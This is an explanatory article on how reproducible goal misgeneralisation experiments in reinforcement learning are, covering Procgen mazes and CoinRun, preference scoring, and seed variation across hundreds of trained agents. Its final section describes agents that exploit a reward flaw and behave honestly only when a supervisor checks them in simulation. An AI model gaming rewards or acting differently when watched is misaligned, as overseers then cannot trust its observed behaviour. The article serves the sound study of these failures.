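# Reproducibility of goal misgeneralisation experiments in reinforcement learning

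## What goal misgeneralisation is and what it means to reproduce it

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a trained AI system stays competent in a situation that its training did not include, but pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations, in small video games, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that the failure might be more dangerous than incompetence, because a system that capably pursues the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

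The demonstrations use neural networks, which turn out partly by chance. Whether another team, or the same team starting again, would get the same result depends on what they repeat and on what the first team claimed.

### The maze example

In reinforcement learning, a designer places an *agent*, a program that chooses actions, in an environment and sets a numerical *reward* for the outcome the designer wants. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. In one of the games that Langosco and colleagues used, the agent controls a mouse in a maze. At each step the agent receives a picture of the maze and moves the mouse up, down, left or right. Reaching a piece of cheese earns the reward and ends the episode, which is one attempt at one maze. The agent's *policy* is its rule for turning observations into actions. Here the policy is a neural network, and training changes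 the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers.

A program generates the mazes, each of which is called a *level*. During training, the walls differ from level to level, but the cheese is always in the top right corner. A *training run* is the complete training of one agent from scratch. It produces a fixed network, called the *saved agent* or checkpoint, which researchers can test repeatedly. The *random seed* is a number that determines the random elements of the run. In the maze experiments in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), a new seed changes both the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on.

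After training, Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese to random places. The mouse still found its way through the mazes, but it went to the top right corner instead of to the cheese. Researchers call this kind of test *out-of-distribution*, because training included no such situations. New walls alone would not have made the test out-of-distribution, since the walls also varied during training.

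The maze belongs to Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the set to measure how well agents perform on levels they have not seen. The agent receives each level as a 64 × 64 pixel colour image. In CoinRun, another game in the set, the player starts at the left of the level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right.

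The usual training algorithm for these games is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between playing the game with the current policy and adjusting its weights so that actions which turned out better than expected become more probable. Once an action's probability has moved by a set fraction, such as 20 per cent, moving it further does not improve the training objective, so one batch of experience is less likely to change the policy too much. A single run in Langosco and colleagues' set-up took 200 million steps and about 30 hours on a graphics processor, which discourages anyone from repeating it hundreds of times.

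### The definition

Langosco and colleagues write R for the reward function used in training, which assigns a number to each step of the game. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a changed environment still acts capably but earns little reward under R because it appears to optimise a different reward function, R′. In the maze, R rewards the *intended goal*, reaching the cheese, and R′ rewards a *proxy goal*, reaching the top right corner. R itself is not flawed, and the mouse scores badly on it by seeking the corner. In reward misspecification, by contrast, the designer writes a flawed reward function and the agent scores well on it while doing something unwanted.

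A definition of goal misgeneralisation has to distinguish pursuing a wrong goal from losing capability. A mouse that gets stuck against a wall misses the cheese and gets as little reward as a mouse that pursues the wrong goal. The formal definition compares two probabilities for the path τ that the agent takes. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability that a goal-directed agent would produce τ, averaged over the goals it might have. The second, p_dev(τ), is the probability that a "device", meaning an arbitrary rule from observations to actions, would produce τ, averaged over such rules. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ).

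Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20 × 20 grid, using paths they constructed by rule instead of training an agent. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced a path leading efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it reached a memorised route. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that it is hard to decide which goals to average over and how to weight them.

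Experimenters mostly use simpler measures. In a test with two objects, the *preference score* is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches one object before the other. A *capability score* measures the agent's competence regardless of its goal, for example by the mean number of steps it takes to reach either object. A shift in preference is good evidence of a different goal only if the agent remains as capable as before.

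*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter definition, under which the system must also be capable of the intended goal in the new situation. It counts as capable if a little further tuning would make it do well. A mouse that had never learned to move downwards would fail this condition, even if it ran to the corner perfectly. Two teams using different definitions could therefore count different numbers of cases in identical recordings. Neither definition requires the network to contain anything like a desire. Shah and colleagues state that theirs requires only behaviour that fits a goal, with no internal representation of one.

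Distinguishing goal misgeneralisation from a lack of capability also matters for choosing remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using learned models of its surroundings and of reward. Improving the model of the surroundings would probably reduce incompetent behaviour. But if the model of reward is systematically biased, the same improvement could make matters worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

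### Underspecification

A mouse trained to find cheese can learn to seek the corner instead, because the cheese is in the corner of every training maze. The reward for reaching the cheese (R) and the reward for reaching the corner (R′) therefore arrive at the same moment, and every policy earns the same total under both. PPO adjusts the weights based on reward, and the reward does not distinguish between the two goals.

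Goal misgeneralisation is a case of *underspecification*. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different solutions that perform about equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection D. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.5 and D = 5 give 0.3, as do β = 0.4 and D = 10. Some pairs that fit the early data identically predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. Which pair the fitting procedure returns depends on the starting value of D.

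The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on the standard test, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

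*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves the corresponding point about goals. Suppose that an intended goal and a proxy goal have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but that in some other situation every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is very poor by the intended one. An agent that is capable of the proxy goal everywhere is then also optimal by the intended goal in training, so a training process that may return any capable agent with optimal training behaviour may return this one. The agent misgeneralises in the other situation. The proof establishes that this outcome is possible but gives no probability, and a real training process does not draw evenly from all the agents that meet those criteria.

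The intended and learned goals also do not have to match exactly in training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while avoiding monsters, with shields available for protection. Only apples earned positive reward, and the agent ate some in training, so its experience included evidence that shields had no value of their own. But training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so always preferring shields was good enough. In longer episodes, the agent kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples as a result.

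When the reward is consistent with several goals, inductive bias and chance determine which one the agent learns. *Inductive bias* is the tendency of a network and training algorithm to learn some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect it to favour proxy goals that rest on simpler features or bring more frequent reward. Chance includes the network's starting weights. Reproducibility depends heavily on the balance between the two, because nearly every run will end with the same proxy goal if inductive bias dominates, while the runs will split if chance does. D'Amour and colleagues therefore look for variation between identically trained networks as a sign of underspecification. A lack of variation is harder to interpret, since every mouse might go to the corner even though the maze with its fixed cheese is underspecified by construction.

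### Five kinds of repetition

General accounts of reproducibility classify repetitions of a study by what they keep the same. The National Academies' *New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes between recomputing a result from the original data and code and getting consistent results on the same question with different data. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) uses four terms. A result is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives it again, replicable if the same analysis of new data does, robust if a new analysis of the same data does, and generalisable if a new analysis of new data does.

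Reinforcement learning does not fit this scheme neatly, because the agent generates its own training data by acting, so a new seed changes the data as well as the starting weights. A finer division is more useful for experiments on goal misgeneralisation.

| Repetition | What changes | What agreement would show |
|---|---|---|
| The same saved agent on new levels | The test levels only | The behaviour is a stable property of this network |
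| The same procedure with a new seed | Starting weights and training levels | The procedure tends to produce the behaviour |
| The same task drawn differently | Colours, shapes or backgrounds | The result does not depend on one set of images |
| The same idea in a rebuilt environment | The game's code, and usually its size, rewards and length of training | The result does not depend on one implementation |
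| The same data analysed again | The calculation | The conclusion follows from the recordings |

The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, the red, green and blue *colour channels*, so redrawing the objects can be more than a cosmetic change. Pure yellow has high values in the red and green channels and zero in the blue, so a red line shares a high red value with a yellow line, and a blue line does not. Testing the agent on new drawings can show whether "colour" accurately describes what the network has learned to detect.

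Rebuilding the environment is the most demanding way to repeat an experiment, and the hardest to interpret when it fails. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) built their own mazes and trained agents to find coloured shapes in them. The mazes were 8 × 8 cells, the images were 128 × 128 pixels, and each stage of training lasted 3 million steps. Agents received a small penalty for each step that did not reach the goal. Agreement with earlier results despite so many differences would be impressive, but any of these differences could explain a disagreement.

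A new analysis can change a conclusion without any new training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek placed an invisible object in the maze and found that an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on it about 20 per cent of the time, merely because it lay on the way. Given this *accidental-contact rate*, they interpret a preference score of 80 per cent as full preference, whereas someone looking only at the raw number would see a moderate preference. However, neither reanalysis nor rerunning the old code can repair a fault in the recordings. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) points out that the same code, data and description will probably give the same results, including any errors.

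That review reports that a study can agree with an earlier one by reproducing its outcome, its analysis or only its interpretation. If one team's agents choose the yellow object in 90 per cent of episodes and another's in 70 per cent, the outcomes differ, but both teams may still conclude that the agents prefer yellow.

### Three claims of different strength

A demonstration of goal misgeneralisation can support the claim that at least one agent misgeneralises, that a particular training procedure usually produces such agents, or that agents in general favour a certain kind of proxy goal. Researchers can easily move from one claim to the next without enough evidence. Pineau and colleagues list over-claiming among the causes of irreproducible work, such as drawing conclusions from too few experiments or making claims that do not match the hypothesis.

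One saved agent is enough to establish that some agent misgeneralises, provided that the test shows both retained competence and a different goal. If a second run produces a mouse that seeks the cheese, the claim still holds because the first mouse went to the corner. Only a measurement fault could overturn it, such as mistaking a lost mouse for a competent one.

A claim that training usually produces a certain behaviour is a claim about training runs, so the evidence for it has to come from multiple runs. Testing one trained agent in ten thousand more mazes would describe that agent very precisely but would not show how agents from other runs behave. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across multiple random seeds, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many seeds they used. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing only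 the seed could change which object an agent preferred, and they warn that an explanation of one checkpoint's behaviour might not hold after retraining.

Testing a claim about agents in general requires many agents, with different training goals, drawings, networks and environments. Langosco and colleagues left it to future work to determine which proxy goals agents are most likely to learn. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow line, mostly chose a yellow gem over a red line, which suggests a preference for colour. Brown and Young found that shape tended to influence their agents' choices more strongly than colour. Both findings can be correct for their respective mazes, and running a hundred more seeds of the yellow-line maze would not establish which holds more generally. For their main analysis, Brown and Young trained 108 agents, each on a different goal or sequence of goals. This variety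 helps test the general claim, but with one agent per sequence, they could not measure how much the result for a given sequence varies with the seed.

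## The first demonstrations and how much evidence they gave

Langosco and colleagues released their experiments in 2021, when they still called the problem "objective robustness failure", and published them at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2022. They altered Procgen games to make four environments. In each one, they trained an agent with one arrangement of objects and tested it with a new one.

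| Environment | What earned reward in training | What changed in the test | Proxy goal inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | A coin, always at the right end of the level | The coin lay in a random reachable place | Move right |
| Maze with a fixed corner | Cheese, always in the top right corner | The cheese lay in a random place | Go to the top right corner |
| Maze with a yellow line | A yellow diagonal line in a random place | A red line and a yellow gem replaced it | Go to the yellow object |
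| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | There were twice as many keys as chests | Collect keys |

Each training run spread its 200 million steps over 100,000 generated levels, an average of about 2,000 steps per level. The network had no memory and received one picture at a time. Langosco and colleagues published their code, so other teams could repeat the experiments. But at 30 hours per run, running each of the four experiments ten times would take about 1,200 hours, or 50 days, on a single V100 graphics processor.

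### CoinRun

The agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin lies next to the wall at the right end of the level, and reaching it ends the episode. When the team moved the coin, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. An agent can also simply lose capability in the same game. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this in their conference talk slides by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives.

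The experiment recorded a failure of capability if the agent died or got stuck, and goal misgeneralisation if it reached the end of the level without the coin. However, it counted deaths on training levels and missed coins on test levels, so the death count can't be used to tell whether moving the coin made the agent less capable. This hardly affects the episodes recorded as goal misgeneralisation, because an agent has to be competent to reach the end.

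An agent that runs to the end of the level might have the proxy goal of moving right, or of reaching the tall wall that always stood beside the coin. To test which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, whereas an agent whose goal was the wall would have stopped there or come back. If all 114 cases came from one saved agent, as the description suggests, that agent's true rate of passing through the wall is very probably above 97 per cent, but another training run could still have produced an agent that stops.

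The team also tested a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published, using levels where the coin had been moved. This agent too ran to the right-hand end and collected the coin only when it happened to bump into it. The agreement is more impressive because the agent had learned on an older version of the game with slightly different graphics, but the test adds only one agent.

### The invisible coin

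To estimate how often an agent in CoinRun would touch a coin by accident, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often it would collect a coin it could not see. An agent that ignores coins should miss visible and invisible ones about equally often. The trained agent misgeneralised less often than this baseline, even when every coin in its training had been at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues report this gap without explaining it.

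One possible explanation is that the agent had learned mostly to move right and slightly to approach coins, in which case it did not ignore the coin completely. Another is that seeing the coin changed the agent's movements without attracting it. For example, the agent might jump more often when an unfamiliar object appears in the middle of a level, and some of those jumps would hit the coin.

A third explanation is that misplaced coins caused more deaths. This would also lower the rate, because an episode counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent reaches the end. The team counted deaths on training levels, so its figures cannot rule this out. Researchers could distinguish an attraction to coins from a rise in deaths by counting collected coins, missed coins and deaths on the same test levels, once with the coin visible and once with it invisible.

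*CoinRun* (2023), a paper on preventing goal misgeneralisation in this game, describes a similar puzzle. Its standard agent, trained on the same number of levels for the same number of steps, beat the paper's baseline by 3.63 per cent. The paper suggests that the agent might have learned only to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. An agent that survives longer has more chances to hit a coin by accident, so it could outperform a less skilful baseline without seeking coins. This does not explain the result with the invisible coin if the blind agent is the same trained network, because both would then be equally good at surviving.

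The gap does not undermine the central observation that a competent agent ran past coins it could have collected. But a second team would need the same baseline to interpret its own count of collected coins.

### The actor and the critic

The team used PPO to train a network with two outputs. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses this estimate to determine whether an action turned out better than expected. Both outputs depend on the same image-processing layers, but the actor doesn't use the critic's estimates after training, so the two can generalise differently.

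Langosco and colleagues measured the critic's estimates on images from the beginning, middle and end of CoinRun levels and from beyond the end, with and without a coin in view (n = 950). The estimates were much higher at the end than at the beginning or in the middle, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also calculated how strongly each pixel influenced the estimate and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. They were cautious about these pixel maps because it is often unclear why an object appears to raise or lower the estimate, and they allowed that the coin might still matter somewhat.

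In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the actor then carried on through it. The critic had learned to value being at the wall and the actor had learned to move right, although the reward was for the coin. The team concludes that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases, and warns that an agent could misgeneralise even if its critic had learned the correct values.

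A less striking possibility is that the actor kept moving right only because it never learned a rule for stopping. No training level had anything beyond the wall, so training never gave it a reason to stop there. Either way, a team that examined only the critic would report that the agent wants to reach the wall, while a team that watched only the agent's movements would report that it wants to move right. Both reports could be accurate for the same checkpoint, so a repetition has to measure the same output as the original.

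The critic's estimates do not respond to the coin, so they would not reveal any slight tendency of the actor to move toward coins. This is also relevant to the invisible-coin baseline.

### The two maze experiments

Langosco and colleagues found that the mouse still tended to go to the top right corner when the cheese's position varied within a small area around that corner during training. They report no preference score for the fixed-corner agent and no test like the one with the invisible coin. Such a test would have been useful because a mouse heading for the corner also finds any cheese on its route.

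In the yellow line experiment, the line appears in random places during training, so the agent cannot use position as a proxy. It can recognise the line only by colour or shape, either of which is enough to identify it. In the test, the agent chose the yellow gem over the red line 89 per cent of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

If the 102 cases are independent episodes of one saved agent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 82 to 94 per cent, given chance variation between mazes. The gem's score may also be too high. The team describes leaving out mazes in which the line blocks the gem, but does not mention leaving out mazes in which the gem blocks the line. The game generates its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two cells, so in those mazes a mouse heading for the line must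 touch the gem first. If those mazes stayed in, they raised the gem's score whatever the agent preferred. They would have to be very common to account for a score of 89 per cent, so the preference is probably real, but its exact strength is uncertain.

Maze size also affects this. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who worked with the same code, describe mazes from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 cells with a limit of 500 steps per episode. In a nine-cell maze, one object will often lie on the path to the other. A single percentage over all sizes therefore combines results from mazes that reveal the agent's preference with results from mazes that barely test it.

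The training reward is equally consistent with a designer who wanted lines and one who wanted yellow things, and Langosco and colleagues accept that the result is goal misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted lines. The test contained no yellow line, so no choice could have earned the training reward. The experiment is best understood as measuring which feature the agent relies on when colour and shape disagree.

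In an earlier version of the experiment, the team trained an agent to reach a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went for the star. Agents preferred the yellow object to the red one in both versions, so the results could not show whether they favour colour in general or respond to something particular about these two colours. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also later found flaws in the drawings of the line and the gem.

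### Keys and Chests

The agent in this maze picks up keys, and opening a chest uses up one key. Only opening a chest earns reward. In training there are twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key is worth collecting. In the test there are twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys are useless.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. They infer that it had learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. It may have learned this because collecting keys brings success more often than opening chests does. Unlike reaching the corner in the maze, this proxy goal did not match the intended goal perfectly during training.

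"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" does not report how often the agent in its keys-and-chests experiment collected surplus keys. It plots the agent's average reward, which was much lower in the test than in training. The two averages are hard to compare because the scarcer of keys and chests limits how many chests the agent can open, and that limit may differ between training and the test. Each average would be more informative as a share of the largest reward available.

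The behaviour also fits an agent that collects every key and then opens every chest, which would lose time but no chests. Training multiplies future reward by 0.999 for each step of delay, so a detour of 100 steps lowers the value of later rewards by only about 10 per cent. The team's definition requires low reward in the test, so an agent that opened all the chests a little late would be a doubtful case. An agent that spent the rest of the episode chasing the keys in its inventory while chests remained closed would be a much clearer one, but the team says only that this happened occasionally.

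### The formal test of agency

To calculate p_agt and p_dev on their 20 × 20 grid, Langosco and colleagues had to specify which agents and devices to average over. For the agents, they treated every accessible square as an equally likely goal. Each agent takes a random step with probability ε and otherwise moves towards its goal, and they averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1. For the devices, they allowed rules that depend only on the type of cell directly ahead (empty, wall, start or goal). They again included some random steps and averaged over all such rules.

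They then constructed four kinds of path.

| Path | log p_agt | log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to a goal in its usual place | −5.7 | −20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the usual place after the goal has moved | −14.1 | −30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps until the path meets a memorised route | −72 | −69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the goal's new place | −10.5 | −30.5 | 0.9999 |

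If an agent and a device are equally likely at the start, the probability that an agent produced a path is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev). For the shortest route to the goal's old place, the natural logarithms of p_agt and p_dev differ by 15.9, which makes an agent about eight million times more likely than a device. For the path with random steps, a device is more likely by about 14 to 1. The calculation gives the same probability of agency whether the path leads to the old place or the new one. The low reward for going to the old place then identifies that path as goal misgeneralisation.

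This confirms that the definition can separate clear cases on a small grid, but not that the trained Procgen agents meet it. The team designed the path to the goal's old location to imitate the maze agents, but never ran the calculation on those agents' recorded paths. For CoinRun, the result would not be obvious, because a rule such as "move right, and jump if there is an obstacle ahead" is itself a device and could account for much of the agent's behaviour. Whether the calculation favoured an agent or a device might then depend on which devices the experimenter allowed. The evidence that the Procgen agents pursue goals comes from watching them navigate capably and from tests such as the permeable wall.

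### Examples from other systems

Shah and colleagues looked for goal misgeneralisation in a wider range of systems. DeepMind's (2022) summary of their work describes an agent that has to visit spheres in the correct order. The agent had learned to follow another agent. When paired with an "anti-expert", it kept following and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe that reward.

Another example uses Gopher, a large language model. The researchers prompted it with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each had two unknowns, and the model asked for their values before answering. When a test expression had no unknowns, Gopher still asked a redundant question before answering. The test involved no retraining, so the natural way to repeat it is to vary the examples in the prompt and the test expressions, rather than the random seed for training.

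These cases make it less likely that goal misgeneralisation is peculiar to Procgen, but they are weaker evidence of how reliably any one procedure produces it. On their paper's website, Shah and colleagues show videos, which they label "cherry-picked", of a CoinRun agent running to the end of levels in which the coin has moved. Selected videos can prove that an agent sometimes behaves this way, but not how often it does so across episodes, let alone how often training runs produce such an agent.

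### How many training runs support the results

In the conference version of their paper, Langosco and colleagues state that the behaviour in each experiment was "consistent across ten random seeds". In a later revision, they refer only to multiple random seeds. They do not report results for individual seeds or define "consistent" in either version. For the yellow-line maze, it could mean that each of the ten agents chose the gem in roughly 89 per cent of cases, or only that each chose it more often than not.

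Only the ten seeds give evidence about what would happen if someone trained the agent again. The other samples (102 choices, 114 passages through the wall and 950 images) are much larger, but they give evidence only about agents that already exist.

Ten matching runs are informative if each run had a clear outcome. If half of all runs would learn some other goal, the chance that all ten would learn the reported proxy goal is about 1 in 1,000. The chance is about 6 per cent if a quarter of runs would learn another goal, and about 35 per cent if a tenth would. Ten matching runs therefore make it very likely that most runs produce the reported behaviour, but an exception that occurs in one run out of ten could easily not appear among them.

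The data strongly support the claim that at least one agent misgeneralises its goal. The CoinRun and fixed-corner agents are the best examples, since they moved capably through unfamiliar levels but passed by the object that had earned them reward. The yellow-line agent is an example only if we assume the designer wanted lines. The Keys and Chests agent is harder to judge without a count of the chests it left closed.

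There is moderate support for the claim that a training procedure usually produces such agents. It rests on one sentence about ten seeds, although the agent that other researchers had trained independently makes the CoinRun result more credible. The published figures do not show how much the 89 per cent varies from run to run.

The experiments give little evidence about which proxy goals agents in general prefer. Langosco and colleagues wrote in the 2021 preprint that their experiments show that such failures exist and illustrate some of the causes, but do not prove that the failures will occur in problems of interest. All four Procgen experiments used PPO and the same network design. A preference for yellow over lines, or for moving right over collecting coins, could therefore result from that combination of algorithm and network, from the way the games present their objects, or from both.

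## Retraining the same agent with many random seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek retrained the yellow-line agent with far more seeds than the ten that Langosco and colleagues had used. They started from the original code and settings, but each run took about 40 hours on a graphics processor, so a hundred runs would have taken more than five months on one processor. They therefore simplified the maze until a run took about 40 minutes, which reduced the time for a hundred runs to about 67 hours.

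### The simplified maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek always used a maze of 5 × 5 cells that filled the whole picture, instead of varying its size. Agents learn to cross such a small maze quickly, so 10 million training steps were enough, instead of 200 million.

Two other changes gave each test episode a clear outcome. The new mazes had no dead ends, so neither object could block the only way to the other. Collecting either object ended the episode, so an agent could not collect both. The team also redrew the line and the gem in pure colours because the original drawings had faults.

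The first agent trained in this maze reproduced the original result. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, it reached the gem first 81 per cent of the time.

The later runs changed the maze, the drawings and the length of training all at once, so they measure how much the seed matters in the simplified procedure and give only indirect evidence about the original one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also concede that such a simple environment might not be diverse enough for agents to learn any meaningful generalisation.

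### Measuring preference and capability

The team trained 100 agents, changing only the random seed, and tested them all on the same 1,000 new levels. Some mazes put one object much closer to the agent than the other, so if each agent had its own set of mazes, an unbalanced set could look like a preference. With 1,000 levels, the chance error in an agent's preference score is at most about 3 percentage points either way, so a 20-point gap between two agents is a real difference between their networks.

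The capability score, again a mean number of steps, is about 4 for a trained agent and about 96 for one that moves at random. Episodes stop after 500 steps, so a few failures raise the mean sharply. An agent that needs 4 steps in 98 per cent of levels and gets stuck in the rest averages about 14. In principle, an agent could be fully capable in more than half of the levels and still have a mean of 200, though Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw this. A mean near 4 is easier to interpret, because an agent can only achieve it if it almost never fails.

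The preference score needs correcting for the accidental-contact rate of about 20 per cent, so a score of 80 per cent indicates a full preference. An agent that heads for the gem in a share *p* of episodes should score about 0.2 + 0.6*p*, so a score of 65 per cent would mean that it headed for the gem in three quarters of episodes.

This conversion assumes that all agents touch the other object equally often. The team describes measuring the rate with a single agent, and another agent might take a different route in a maze that has several. Some agents that had trained on a red line chose it over a green or blue line in more than 80 per cent of episodes, which is hard to explain if they simply ignored the other line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents avoided it, perhaps because they perceived it as a wall. The correction also applies only to these small mazes. Langosco and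 colleagues' figure of 89 per cent came from mazes that were often much larger, where accidental contact is probably rarer.

An agent that scores near 50 per cent might go to whichever object is nearer, choose differently from level to level, or wander because it recognises neither object. Short episodes rule out wandering, but telling the other two apart would require level-by-level records.

### One hundred agents, three tests

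In the original test, with a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents stayed capable and strongly preferred the gem, but several equally capable agents had no preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek plot the agents as dots and do not count those with no preference. If there were five, ten new runs would produce no such agent about 60 per cent of the time, so the ten consistent seeds that Langosco and colleagues reported are compatible with a few agents having no preference.

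The team then tested the same saved agents with a green line instead of a red one. Many now chose the line, while others still chose the yellow gem. Agent-3016 and Agent-3472, named after their seeds, were both fully capable, but Agent-3016 preferred the line and Agent-3472 preferred the gem. If the designer wanted lines, Agent-3472 misgeneralised its goal in this test and Agent-3016 did not, although both came from the same training procedure.

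Agent-3016 may not have learned the intended goal either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think agents chose the green line because they had learned to find the yellow one through the green colour channel. Such an agent would choose correctly here but fail with differently coloured objects.

Both tests used the same trained agents, so the agents already differed when most of them chose the gem over the red line. Agreement between seeds in one test is therefore weak evidence that the agents have learned the same thing. With a blue line, every agent preferred the gem, though some lost capability. The preferences of the same 100 agents were almost uniform, divided or completely uniform depending on the colour of one object, so any statement about how much the seed matters has to specify the test.

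Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible in only one colour channel. They expected no goal misgeneralisation, because the agents had no choice of channel. But when these agents were offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half pursued the gem. The researchers could not explain the split.

Some of these agents may have avoided the yellow line because of its unfamiliar green component, just as some red-line agents seemed to avoid green lines, but the team did not test this. Either way, the seed still affected the agents' behaviour even when they had only one colour channel to use in training.

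### The search for outliers

After noticing unusual agents in these experiments, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 more to reach a white line on a black background. White is visible in all three colour channels, which gives agents more ways to learn the task. The team tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and recorded its preference and capability for each pair. This produced 22 measures per agent, from about 5.6 million episodes in total. They searched the results with clustering and outlier-detection tools, and by sorting the agents on these measures and others derived from them.

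Of the 512 agents trained on a white line, only Agent-439 strongly preferred colour to shape while remaining highly capable, choosing a white gem over a yellow line. By contrast, most agents trained on a yellow line in another experiment followed colour when choosing between a yellow gem and a red line. The tests are not equivalent, however, because yellow shares two of its three colour channels with white.

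Other agents were unusual in different ways. Agent-2875 performed worse than a random agent when both lines were visible in only one channel, and it strongly preferred purple lines. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Agent-9510 lost much of its capability when a maze contained two white lines. Agent-6406 seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but the team considers this cycle almost certainly a statistical artefact because the scores were all so close to 50 per cent.

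The evidence about these individual agents is good, except for Agent-6406. Over 1,000 levels, the preference score of an agent with no preference would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. A score near 80 per cent would be about 19 standard deviations from 50, which is too far for luck to be a plausible explanation, even after searching through 512 agents and 11 tests.

The evidence about how often such agents occur is much weaker. Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe outliers "on a scale of 1 in 500", but they looked for anything unusual across many measures, and a search like that will nearly always find something. Even if they had chosen the white-gem test in advance, one case among 512 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. To estimate how often Agent-439's behaviour occurs, they would have to define it beforehand and count how many agents in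 a new set show it.

The cause of Agent-439's preference is also unknown, because the seed changes both the starting weights and the training levels. It could be either one or the combination. Researchers could test this by training several agents with Agent-439's starting weights on new levels, and several with new starting weights on Agent-439's levels.

### When the seed makes no difference

Retraining can also produce the same agent every time. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose actions a supervisor can override. In one environment with three states, the agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Either way, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward to earn one extra point. If the agent chooses reality, the supervisor checks what it would do in simulation. If it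 would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a 3-point penalty.

The two researchers trained agents with four algorithms, running each algorithm 100 times. All 100 runs of an algorithm produced the same policy, which chose the same action in each state with a probability above 99 per cent. Policies differed only between algorithms. Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action in every state, chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw, even though the supervisor kept stopping it. An evolutionary algorithm, which searches for policies that earn more reward, behaved honestly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality.

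The most likely reason for this uniformity is that training covered everything in the test. The environment overrode an agent's choice of place 10 per cent of the time and sent it to the other one, so every agent experienced both. Each available action had its own reward, and the test used the same three states as training. The maze agents, by contrast, had never encountered a green line or a gem, so no reward had depended on how they responded to either.

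The learning method also affects how much the results vary between seeds. Three of the four algorithms store a separate number for each combination of state and action. Langlois and Everitt prove that these numbers converge to unique values, whatever their starting values, if the agent keeps trying every combination, the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate and, for one of the algorithms, a solution exists. A neural network trained with PPO has no such guarantee, and it must also respond to images unlike any it received in training. But the proof doesn't cover the evolutionary algorithm either, and its results were just as uniform over 100 runs. This suggests that the task itself caused much of the agreement.

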